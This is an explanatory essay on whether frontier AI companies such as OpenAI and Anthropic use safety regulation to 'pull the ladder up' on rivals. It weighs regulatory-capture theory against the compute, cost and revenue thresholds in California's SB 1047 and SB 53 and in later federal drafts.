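# The "pulling the ladder up" charge against frontier AI regulation and its rebuttal

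## What does it mean to say that AI companies are pulling the ladder up?

Pulling the ladder up means reaching a good position and then stopping others from getting there the same way. In AI policy, critics use the phrase to accuse the companies that build the most capable systems, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have asked governments to regulate their own industry, arguing that very capable AI could do catastrophic harm. Critics answer that the rules would cost the leaders little and would stop startups and other rivals from catching up. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accused Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" on younger firms by endorsing new legal liability, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. The usual reply is that the proposed laws apply only above thresholds of training compute, training cost or company revenue that newcomers do not reach.

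Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but it is expensive, so lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for a model's capability and its developer's wealth. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their frontier models private and sell access to the models, so a good open-weight model competes with their products, and customers pay only to run it.

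### Capture, bootleggers and rivals' costs

The accusation draws on an economic idea much older than AI: regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. Most discussions of capture start with the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in his famous 1971 article. Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, while accepting that industry has a legitimate role in making policy.

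In that article, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it operates "primarily for [the industry's] benefit". A powerful industry would prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that the old ones then have to share it with. Stigler's evidence came from licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938, and the number of federally licensed trucking firms kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

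A company can also benefit from a rule that shuts nobody out, if the rule burdens its competitors more than itself. Backing such a rule to gain an advantage is called raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that the strategy can be profitable even if the rival stays in business, since a high-cost competitor is less of a threat than a low-cost one. Stigler had already described a similar case. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

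Nobody campaigns for such a rule by saying what it is for. The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the standard picture of how it passes anyway, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle's 1983 article. Baptists lobby for a ban on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and the bootleggers, who sell illegally, get a day without legal competition, as Reason's *Bootleggers and Baptists* retells the story. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2025) reprints, Yandle wrote that industry and labor want from regulators "protection from competition, from technological change", and that a well-built regulation can provide it while citizens believe it serves only the public. In the AI version the people who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers. (The companies would say they are Baptists too.)

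Stigler's theory is good at explaining how industries bend existing rules but much worse at explaining why new ones appear. An article in ProMarket (2021) observes that industries oppose new regulation too often for the theory to explain why it is introduced. Capture can also weaken rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued the stories that people use to justify capture by large AI firms, and one of the most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which is roughly what the critics of AI safety bills say.

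### How a rule can favor the firms that are already large

Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $2 million a year on lawyers, auditors and paperwork. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% for a startup with $5 million. If the startup closes, the large company may pick up its customers. A second article in ProMarket distinguishes the direct effect of such a rule, which is higher costs for every firm, from the indirect effect, which is less competition for the firms that survive. For the most profitable firms, the gain from reduced competition can exceed the added costs, in which case it is rational for them to support the rule.

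The example assumes that the smallest firm pays the full cost of compliance, but real regulation often exempts it. *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reproduces a measurement by the economists Trebbi and Zhang of the share of firms' labor costs that goes to compliance. The share rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls, and at its peak it is 40 to 50% higher than for the smallest firms. The center links this pattern to exemptions that end too early. If AI follows the same pattern, the compliance burden would be heaviest, relative to labor costs, for growing, mid-sized firms.

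Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, audience statistics and social-media features. They drew more than 27,000 sites from the top 2,000 in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018 they browsed those sites as if from France, using a tool that recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after enforcement began on May 25, the number of ties between sites and vendors had dropped 15%. Because sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, concentration in the vendor market had risen 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for most of that increase.

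By the end of 2018, both vendor use and concentration had returned to their old levels overall. In advertising, however, concentration rose 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. Johnson and colleagues trust the one-week figures more, because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean control group for the longer period. They observed market shares, not prices. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the websites were reacting to a law that nobody was yet enforcing against them.

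Customers dropped the small vendors, perhaps because a well-known vendor looked legally safer, and this could happen without any lobbyist planning it. In the invented example, by contrast, compliance costs bankrupted the small vendors.

The GDPR exempts small firms from very little. It covers EU firms and foreign firms that target EU residents, whatever their size. Its main concession in 2018 freed organizations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, provided their data processing was occasional and low-risk. The study is therefore decent evidence that a law with almost no threshold can favor the largest firms, at least for a while, but it is weak evidence about AI bills like California's SB 1047, whose defenders base their case on its threshold.

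### Motive, effect and authorship

The phrase "pulling the ladder up" mixes together three claims that need different evidence. The claim about motive is that the companies back rules in order to block rivals. The claim about effect is that the rules would block rivals, whatever anyone intended. The claim about authorship is that the companies write the rules themselves.

Motive is the hardest part of the charge to establish. The bootlegger and the Baptist ask for the same law, one for profit and the other on principle, so an observer cannot infer the motive from the request alone. A case where a company's stated principle conflicts with its commercial interest could help.

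Regulation can pull the ladder up without anyone intending it. A Cato Institute article on American car regulation argued that requirements that look uniform and fair can inadvertently cripple smaller manufacturers, because the burden falls harder on them. A bad motive doesn't guarantee the effect either, since a company may lobby for a barrier and get a law that its rivals comply with easily. To test whether a bill would have this effect, one has to read it, see who it covers and estimate what they would have to spend. High thresholds, which exempt smaller companies, are an answer to the claim about effect. They bear on motive only indirectly, because a company could support an exemption for startups and still hope to burden a large rival above the threshold.

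The columnist Timothy Carney (2026) gave the bluntest version of the claim that AI companies write their own regulations. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published that September, he argued that industry has no need to capture anything because Big Business is already "the father of the regulations". R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* draws on the policy analyst Adam Thierer to describe how this might happen when lawmakers, facing public anxiety and with little expertise of their own, turn to the firms they mean to regulate.

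It is easier to document who wrote a rule than why they wrote it, because drafts and meetings leave records. But knowing who wrote it settles less than it seems to, because a company can draft a rule that binds mainly itself, and people who agree about who wrote a rule can want opposite remedies. Carney calls the result "regulatory robbery". Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in *The New Republic* the same month, that Trump was wrong to say no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

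### From Altman's licence to Sacks's accusation

The modern dispute dates from May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Asked for specific reforms, he proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a new agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

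The rebuttal was also there from the start. Altman suggested basing the licensing threshold on training compute, or preferably on what a model can do, so that startups, independent researchers and open-source developers would be exempt. He said the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and warned against the kind of burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He also told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, which is weak evidence against the crudest version of the claim about his motives. But when Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman saw "benefits and danger" in having few companies at the frontier, one benefit being that there would be fewer to watch.

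Others at the hearing already worried that regulation could favor established companies. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who supported licensing, warned of regulation so heavy that "we just keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley remarked that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting injured people sue the companies instead. Even the established firms disagreed with each other, as IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not think a new agency was necessary.

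Critics outside Congress soon criticised the licence. In July, Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". By October the criticism had shifted from the effects of regulation to the motives of its supporters. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that those calling for regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Later that month he singled out Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and said that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

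Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made the same case to the *Australian Financial Review*. He said some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and that licensing "would crush innovation". He calls the fear "a weapon for lobbyists" in TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*.

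Both men inferred the motive from who stood to gain, and neither produced a document or an inside account in these remarks. The same reasoning can be applied to LeCun, because his employer, Meta, stood to gain if licensing failed. Meta had bet on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) noted the contrast with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier. Anthropic became the main target of the accusation. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also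 quotes Sacks calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was accusing Anthropic of both seeking regulatory capture and harming startups, and he came close to saying that it wrote the state rules.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted Sacks's attack, called it "perplexing". Anthropic had just backed a California transparency law, but Clark said it did so only because Congress had not acted, and that a single federal standard would be better. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds that protected startups could help "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This answers the claim that regulation hurts startups, but does not settle the question of Anthropic's motives. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take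 Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that one company had caused the wave of state laws, and noted that Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, had funded an AI startup serving federal contractors that July.

### Why a licence invites the charge more than a duty to publish

Clark compared the transparency rules he favored to a food label. Altman's 2023 proposal was closer to a pilot's license, and the difference matters a lot to the charge.

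A newcomer needs a licence to operate, and the agency can refuse it, delay it, attach conditions or take it back while established firms carry on selling. Most of Stigler's examples work this way. According to a figure he cites, federal control over the insurance of new banks cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. He also cites a finding that the expense and slowness of federal review made gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state. A startup living on investors' money is badly placed to wait for approval. Because an official decides each case, established firms can also try to capture that official.

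The problem is worse for open-weight models. If the agency withdraws a licence, a company that sells access to its model can switch it off, but a developer that has published the parameters cannot recall the copies. A cautious agency might therefore refuse permission to publish at all, which would remove the competition that Ng had in mind.

Under a duty to publish, a company must disclose information such as how it tests for dangerous abilities, but it does not need approval to train or sell a model. An agency friendly to the incumbents therefore has much less power to hold back their competitors. This is probably why the critics prefer to talk about licences. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks, who had by then left the White House, was repeating the capture charge and saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences.

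Disclosure still costs money, because companies have to write and check the documents, and they may face penalties for publishing a false statement. As Salop and Scheffman argued, a burden can help the leading companies without driving anyone out. But a duty to publish doesn't give an official the power to refuse permission, so the ladder-pulling charge has to rest on how much compliance costs and which companies have to pay for it.

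## How do compute and cost thresholds answer the charge?

The two sides argued this out most thoroughly over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, written by an opponent of the bill, celebrated the veto. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can measure what it did to competition. That leaves only its text, which changed a good deal in those months, and a long dispute over whom it would have burdened.

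### What a developer had to do

In the version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed nearly all its duties on the developer of a "covered model", the bill's term for a model large enough to come under it. Before training the model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and dangerous details, and put senior staff in charge of following it.

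*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, attached more duties to release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

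That ban puts SB 1047 somewhere between the food label and the pilot's license. No official had to approve a model in advance, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in its bill analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that the bill did not create a licensing regime. But the attorney general could ask a court to stop a release. The fines were narrower than critics often suggested. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, they could reach 10% of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had already caused harm or created an imminent risk.

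### Which models the bill covered

Until June 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations). It also covered a model trained with less compute if the developer had reason to expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, describes a similar test. Engineers keep learning to do more with the same compute, so without the performance clause a company could have matched a 2024 frontier model with fewer operations and avoided the rules.

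The June 5 version, one of several amended texts in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), changed the "or" to an "and" and dropped the performance clause. A covered model now had to use both more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute at average cloud prices, with the dollar figure rising with inflation from 2026. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change "makes my heart sink". He expected the dollar threshold to become the binding one before long because compute was getting cheaper. Jack Clark of Anthropic had roughly estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips.

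From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. The agency could therefore have exempted some models, but it could not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million without a new law. Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the cost threshold could not be lowered.

Early versions also let the developer of a covered model claim a limited duty exemption by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the model would not have hazardous capabilities or come close to having them. This was easiest for a model that would be no more capable than one that was already exempt. A developer who got this wrong in good faith had 30 days to report the mistake and had to stop running the model until it complied. The exemption was valuable to a company trying to catch up with the leaders,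 because it could point to their models and skip most of the duties.

The Assembly committee removed the exemption later in June. Developers had to judge whether a model qualified before it existed, which the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, had called a "perpetual catch-22". The committee also saw little reason to exempt some models above the threshold entirely. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the removal sad because it raised the bill's costs without making anyone safer. After the removal, the rebuttal to the ladder-pulling charge depended only on the thresholds.

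The rules on derivative models changed three times. A derivative model is made by modifying another developer's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). At first the bill set no limit on the modification. A company could have used ten times the original compute to modify an open-weight model and called the result a derivative, and the original developer would have been responsible for it. Mowshowitz proposed a cutoff, and the June 5 version made anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of its original training compute responsible for the result. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In August the legislature added a minimum cost of $10 million, which no agency could change.

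Below those thresholds, the original developer stayed responsible, and the Assembly committee doubted that this was workable. OpenAI had told customers that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. So someone else might be able to make a safe model unsafe for almost no money. The final bill softened this by requiring the original developer only to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law.

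### The argument from thresholds

Mowshowitz made his case piecemeal during 2024, mostly in replies to critics, but it comes down to a short argument:

1. The bill's duties fall only on companies that train covered models.
2. Entrants do not train covered models. They build on other companies' models or train smaller ones.
3. Any company that can pay for a covered training run can also pay for the paperwork.
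4. So the bill does not keep entrants out.

In his guide to the final bill he put it more bluntly: SB 1047 "literally applies to Big Tech and not to Little Tech", and several of the biggest companies opposed it. The campaign for the bill took the same line in Safe Secure AI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which promised the vast majority of AI startups little or no new work. (The LessWrong post "On Not Pulling The Ladder Up Behind You", by the meetup organizer Screwtape, concerns keeping community projects open to newcomers and does not discuss AI regulation.)

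The duties fell almost entirely on companies training covered models. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train one, and some whistleblower protections extended slightly beyond covered-model developers, but neither would have burdened a typical startup.

Whether new companies would train covered models depends on the market they want to enter. In the spring of 2024, Mowshowitz thought the bill could affect three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps one model that Meta was then training. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the threshold compute. A startup selling a legal research tool was far below the threshold, but one that wanted to beat OpenAI at the frontier would eventually have had to cross it, because the threshold was meant, roughly, to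 cover frontier models.

A few numbers support the claim about paperwork. Mowshowitz singled out the yearly audit as the one requirement that might impose real costs a careful developer would not otherwise bear. A thinly traded prediction market he had set up gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000. He thought audits were highly unlikely to add more than 1% to the compute cost of a model, given that companies replace their models every few years. He accepted that the larger costs lay in the safety measures themselves and in models that a developer might be unable to release. He answered that a responsible company would bear those costs anyway, but that is an argument about what companies owe the public and doesn't make the costs smaller.

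### Three firms under the final rules

A firm that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight covered model to write up hospital records would have had no obligations under the bill. To become responsible for the resulting model, it would have had to spend more than $10 million and use more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the fine-tuning. At Clark's lower estimate, that much compute cost about $21 million. A firm that only paid for access to someone else's model was even further from these thresholds.

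The hospital firm could still have suffered indirectly, because it needs somebody to publish a good model. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* warned that developers might soon be unable to release harmless models openly and still satisfy the bill. The startups that build on those models would then have to buy from a handful of companies. Mowshowitz granted that startups could be hurt this way, but only if the developer could not release the model with reasonable care, in which case he thought it shouldn't release it. Even if he is right, the exemption would not have protected the hospital firm from losing such a model.

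A startup that trained its own model with $20 million of compute would have stayed outside the final bill, even if the model topped every benchmark. Under the spring version, the same startup might have been covered because its engineers had built a strong model. The bill's $100 million threshold excluded salaries and valued compute at market prices, so a startup that got $120 million worth of compute for $20 million would have exceeded it.

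A startup that had raised enough to spend $150 million on a single training run could buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, by Clark's estimate, which would put its model over both thresholds. It would have had the same obligations as Google, because the thresholds depended on the model's compute and cost, regardless of the company's revenue or age. A $500,000 audit would have added about 0.33% to the startup's compute bill, compared with about 0.033% for a rival spending $1.5 billion. The startup's relative burden would have been ten times as large, but still very small.

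The fines could have reached $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The release ban was probably the bigger worry, especially if the startup planned to publish its model's parameters, although the bill didn't require it to shut down copies outside its control. The exemption doesn't help this firm, so the case against the charge depends entirely on the costs being bearable.

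### What the critics said, and what Mowshowitz conceded

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the performance clause in the spring version. If regulation imposes costs only on large models, a rival can avoid them by building a small model that works as well. Chilson argued that the clause existed to prevent this and so protect the big companies' lasting advantage over competitors. Mowshowitz replied that the clause addressed danger, for which compute was only a proxy, so a smaller model with the same abilities needed the same precautions.

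Both of them can be right, because the clause had a sensible safety purpose and would also have taken away a challenger's cheapest way of competing. Mowshowitz conceded that regulatory requirements can add to moats, and that SB 1047 might do so to some real extent among the companies training frontier models, though he expected the costs to be small next to the price of compute. The June amendment then deleted the clause. Mowshowitz disliked that change more than any other in the new version, but it greatly strengthened his argument, since he could now say that a company spending less than $100 million was exempt however good its model was.

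Brian Chau, another critic, accused the bill's backers of openly setting out to regulate models that could compete with OpenAI. Mowshowitz dismissed this as hyperbole and said the bill addressed real dangers. But he agreed with Chau that the definition of a derivative model was too loose, one of the flaws the June amendment fixed.

Chau made a more careful case at From the New World after the bill passed the state Senate in May. He argued that as training runs grew, the compute threshold would cover at least one model within a year and a wide range of models in about four years. He also argued that the performance clause would cover startups that had built efficient models to stay below the threshold. His point about efficient startups was a fair reading of the text at that time, and Mowshowitz's assurance that the bill affected only a few giant companies was weaker in the spring than it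 became in June.

Jeremy Howard's objections were broader. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), submitted to the bill's authors, he warned that fees, audits and lawyers would be a barrier to entry for small businesses. He also compared an AI model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. If the maker is liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams can afford to make such tools.

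Mowshowitz answered the barrier-to-entry objection by saying that a rule can't block a company it doesn't apply to. He was willing to waive the fees for small businesses, if only to remove the talking point. He thought the bill might help newcomers, who could copy the safety protocols that larger companies had to publish, and he was unsure whether its net effect would be a barrier. He also pointed out that the bill did not make developers liable for every harm their models contributed to, because those who had taken reasonable precautions in good faith had a defense. That defense answers the word processor comparison better than it answers the concern about open-weight models, where the dispute is over which precautions are reasonable once anyone can modify the model.

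Mowshowitz also listed dangers that no threshold removes. Regulatory capture might grow over time, and later officials or lawmakers might expand the requirements unwisely. While the performance clause was still in the bill, he accepted that by 2027 much smaller models might perform well enough that the bill would cover many more companies.

Other critics objected to the proposed regulator. Earlier drafts would have created a new state division to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), overseen by a five-person board. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* called that board "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture" and warned that the division could move the fine-tuning threshold until even small teams had to hire auditors.

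The August amendments dealt with much of this. They abolished the division and wrote the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning into the bill. A nine-member board remained, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, but Mowshowitz thought the changes had greatly reduced the risk of capture. The safety guidance was only advisory, but the rules for the yearly audits were binding and needed the board's approval. An incumbent seeking to capture the board would probably have targeted the audit rules first, and these could have burdened only the few other companies already above the threshold.

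## Do the thresholds go on exempting entrants?

A compute threshold can stop exempting startups even if it never changes. In 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of SB 1047's 10^26 FLOP threshold. By late 2026 the leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In about two and a half years, the threshold went from ten times the compute used by the leading models to a tenth of it. Whether new companies have also crossed it depends mostly on the price of compute.

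### What cheaper compute does to a threshold

Jack Clark estimated that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, a figure Mowshowitz passed on in June 2024. If that price halves, a company can cross a threshold set only at 10^26 FLOP for $35 million. But the compute needed to reach a $100 million threshold rises from about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP (100 divided by 70) to 2.9 × 10^26.

| Price of compute | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | What $100 million buys |
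|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's 2024 estimate | $7 million | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Half of that | $3.5 million | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| A quarter | $1.75 million | $17.5 million | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| An eighth | $0.9 million | $8.75 million | 11.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The halvings are only an illustration, though Clark expected the next generation of Nvidia chips to cut the cost much further. As costs fall, a threshold set only in FLOP covers poorer companies every year, while one set only in dollars exempts bigger and bigger models. SB 1047's final text required a model to exceed both, so whichever threshold was harder to reach determined who was covered. That was still the compute threshold on the older chips, where Clark's figure was $110 million, but it was already the dollar threshold at $70 million.

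Mowshowitz made this complaint about the June amendment, writing that the law had previously "strengthened over time" and would now weaken. Better algorithms add to the effect by getting more capability out of each operation. If compute becomes half as expensive and algorithms need half as much of it, $100 million buys a model that would have cost $400 million before, and its developer is still exempt. Mowshowitz did not expect this to matter much in practice, because the largest companies would soon be spending far more than $100 million and somebody would usually have already surpassed any model under the threshold.

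A fixed compute line has the opposite problem, because it covers more and more models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A large laboratory can train several models in a year, so the forecast doesn't show how many startups would be among the developers. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are unlikely to produce 300 models by themselves. Kumar and Manning also tried a line that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and it covered a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

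### What the exemptions leave out

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. His objection is awkward for both sides of the debate because the feature he criticized was the one that protected startups. Lawmakers had strengthened that feature three months earlier by deleting the performance clause, which would have covered some cheap but capable models.

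If a startup can train a dangerous model for $20 million, a law must either cover the startup or leave the model unregulated. The more startups a law exempts to answer the ladder-pulling charge, the more it relies on the assumption that only expensive models are dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it endorsed SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047. It called the threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

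Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that thresholds might measure companies instead of models, so that regulation would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. A big laboratory could not then escape regulation by training an efficient model cheaply, and a startup that had one very good training run would stay exempt. This addresses the ladder-pulling charge better than it addresses Newsom's worry, because exempting the startup would not make its model any less dangerous.

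### California's revenue line

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold, dropped the cost threshold and added one for revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Amendments meant to address the opposition's concerns raised that figure from $100 million.

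The large developers have to do most of the work. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, summarize their risk assessments at each release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

A startup with $300 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have had those duties under the $100 million threshold. Under the final threshold, it must provide a much shorter report, with details such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Most companies already put this information on a product page. The startup must also report serious safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules.

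Part of the rebuttal still holds even if cheap compute lets new companies cross the compute threshold, because they remain exempt from the expensive part of the law until they also cross the revenue threshold.

*More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written shortly before the final vote, objected that the $500 million revenue line counts all of a company's income, including income unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above that level in 2024, among them banks, hospital systems and retailers. *More on SB 53* argued that the law slightly discourages these firms from training their own frontier models, but conceded that nearly all of them would license someone else's model regardless. I think the ladder-pulling charge fits these firms poorly, since a bank with $500 million in sales can afford to write a safety framework.

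The second defect is that a company's duties jump when its revenue passes $500 million. Economists generally dislike such cliffs because firms may stay small to avoid them. *More on SB 53* gives the example of French rules that begin at fifty employees, and warns that cliffs can reduce the number of challengers that grow large enough to compete with the leaders. California's cliff is fairly small. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold, and a company seems unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. Companies would have more reason to stay small if a law kept the same threshold but imposed costlier duties.

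The revenue threshold also fits badly with the purpose of the law, as the same post points out, because a model does not become safer when a lean startup trains it. California's legislators more or less admitted this in their findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

Other American lawmakers have mostly copied California's numbers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a federal draft with binding requirements for large frontier developers, again those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in SB 53, New York's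 RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also uses that threshold to define a frontier model.

### Sacks and the 10^25 line

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, set the threshold ten times lower. David Sacks wrote on October 17 that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. He raised the objection again on November 30, arguing that the threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models and that the richest companies could most easily absorb the costs.

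Sacks has a good case on the compute threshold alone. At Clark's 2024 price, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. The startup with a $20 million training run, which SB 1047 would have exempted, could buy nearly three times that much compute.

But the draft also has a revenue test. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a two-tier structure with a 10^25 compute line and a $500 million revenue line. Anyone who trains a model above the compute line becomes a "frontier developer", however little they earn. Sacks is therefore right that the definition would cover many startups as compute gets cheaper, but the burden on them depends on the lower tier's duties. If those duties resemble California's, a startup would have to write a short report. If they include the outside evaluations that the draft requires every 180 days, his objection is serious.

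The draft may also cover startups that modify other people's models, because it counts the compute in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification", as Rijo quotes it. If a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model inherits the compute of the original run, it could become a frontier developer after a few hours of work. A reader of *More on SB 53* raised the same question about California's similar wording. The post interprets the California law as placing no duties on companies that only modify someone else's model. That is surely the more sensible reading, but one extra sentence in either text would settle the question.

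Anthropic's published proposal is more lenient toward small companies than its draft bill. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and exempting all others entirely. Because the revenue test counts only AI revenue, banks and retailers would not be covered on the basis of their other sales. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language, but the draft follows the framework only loosely on this point.

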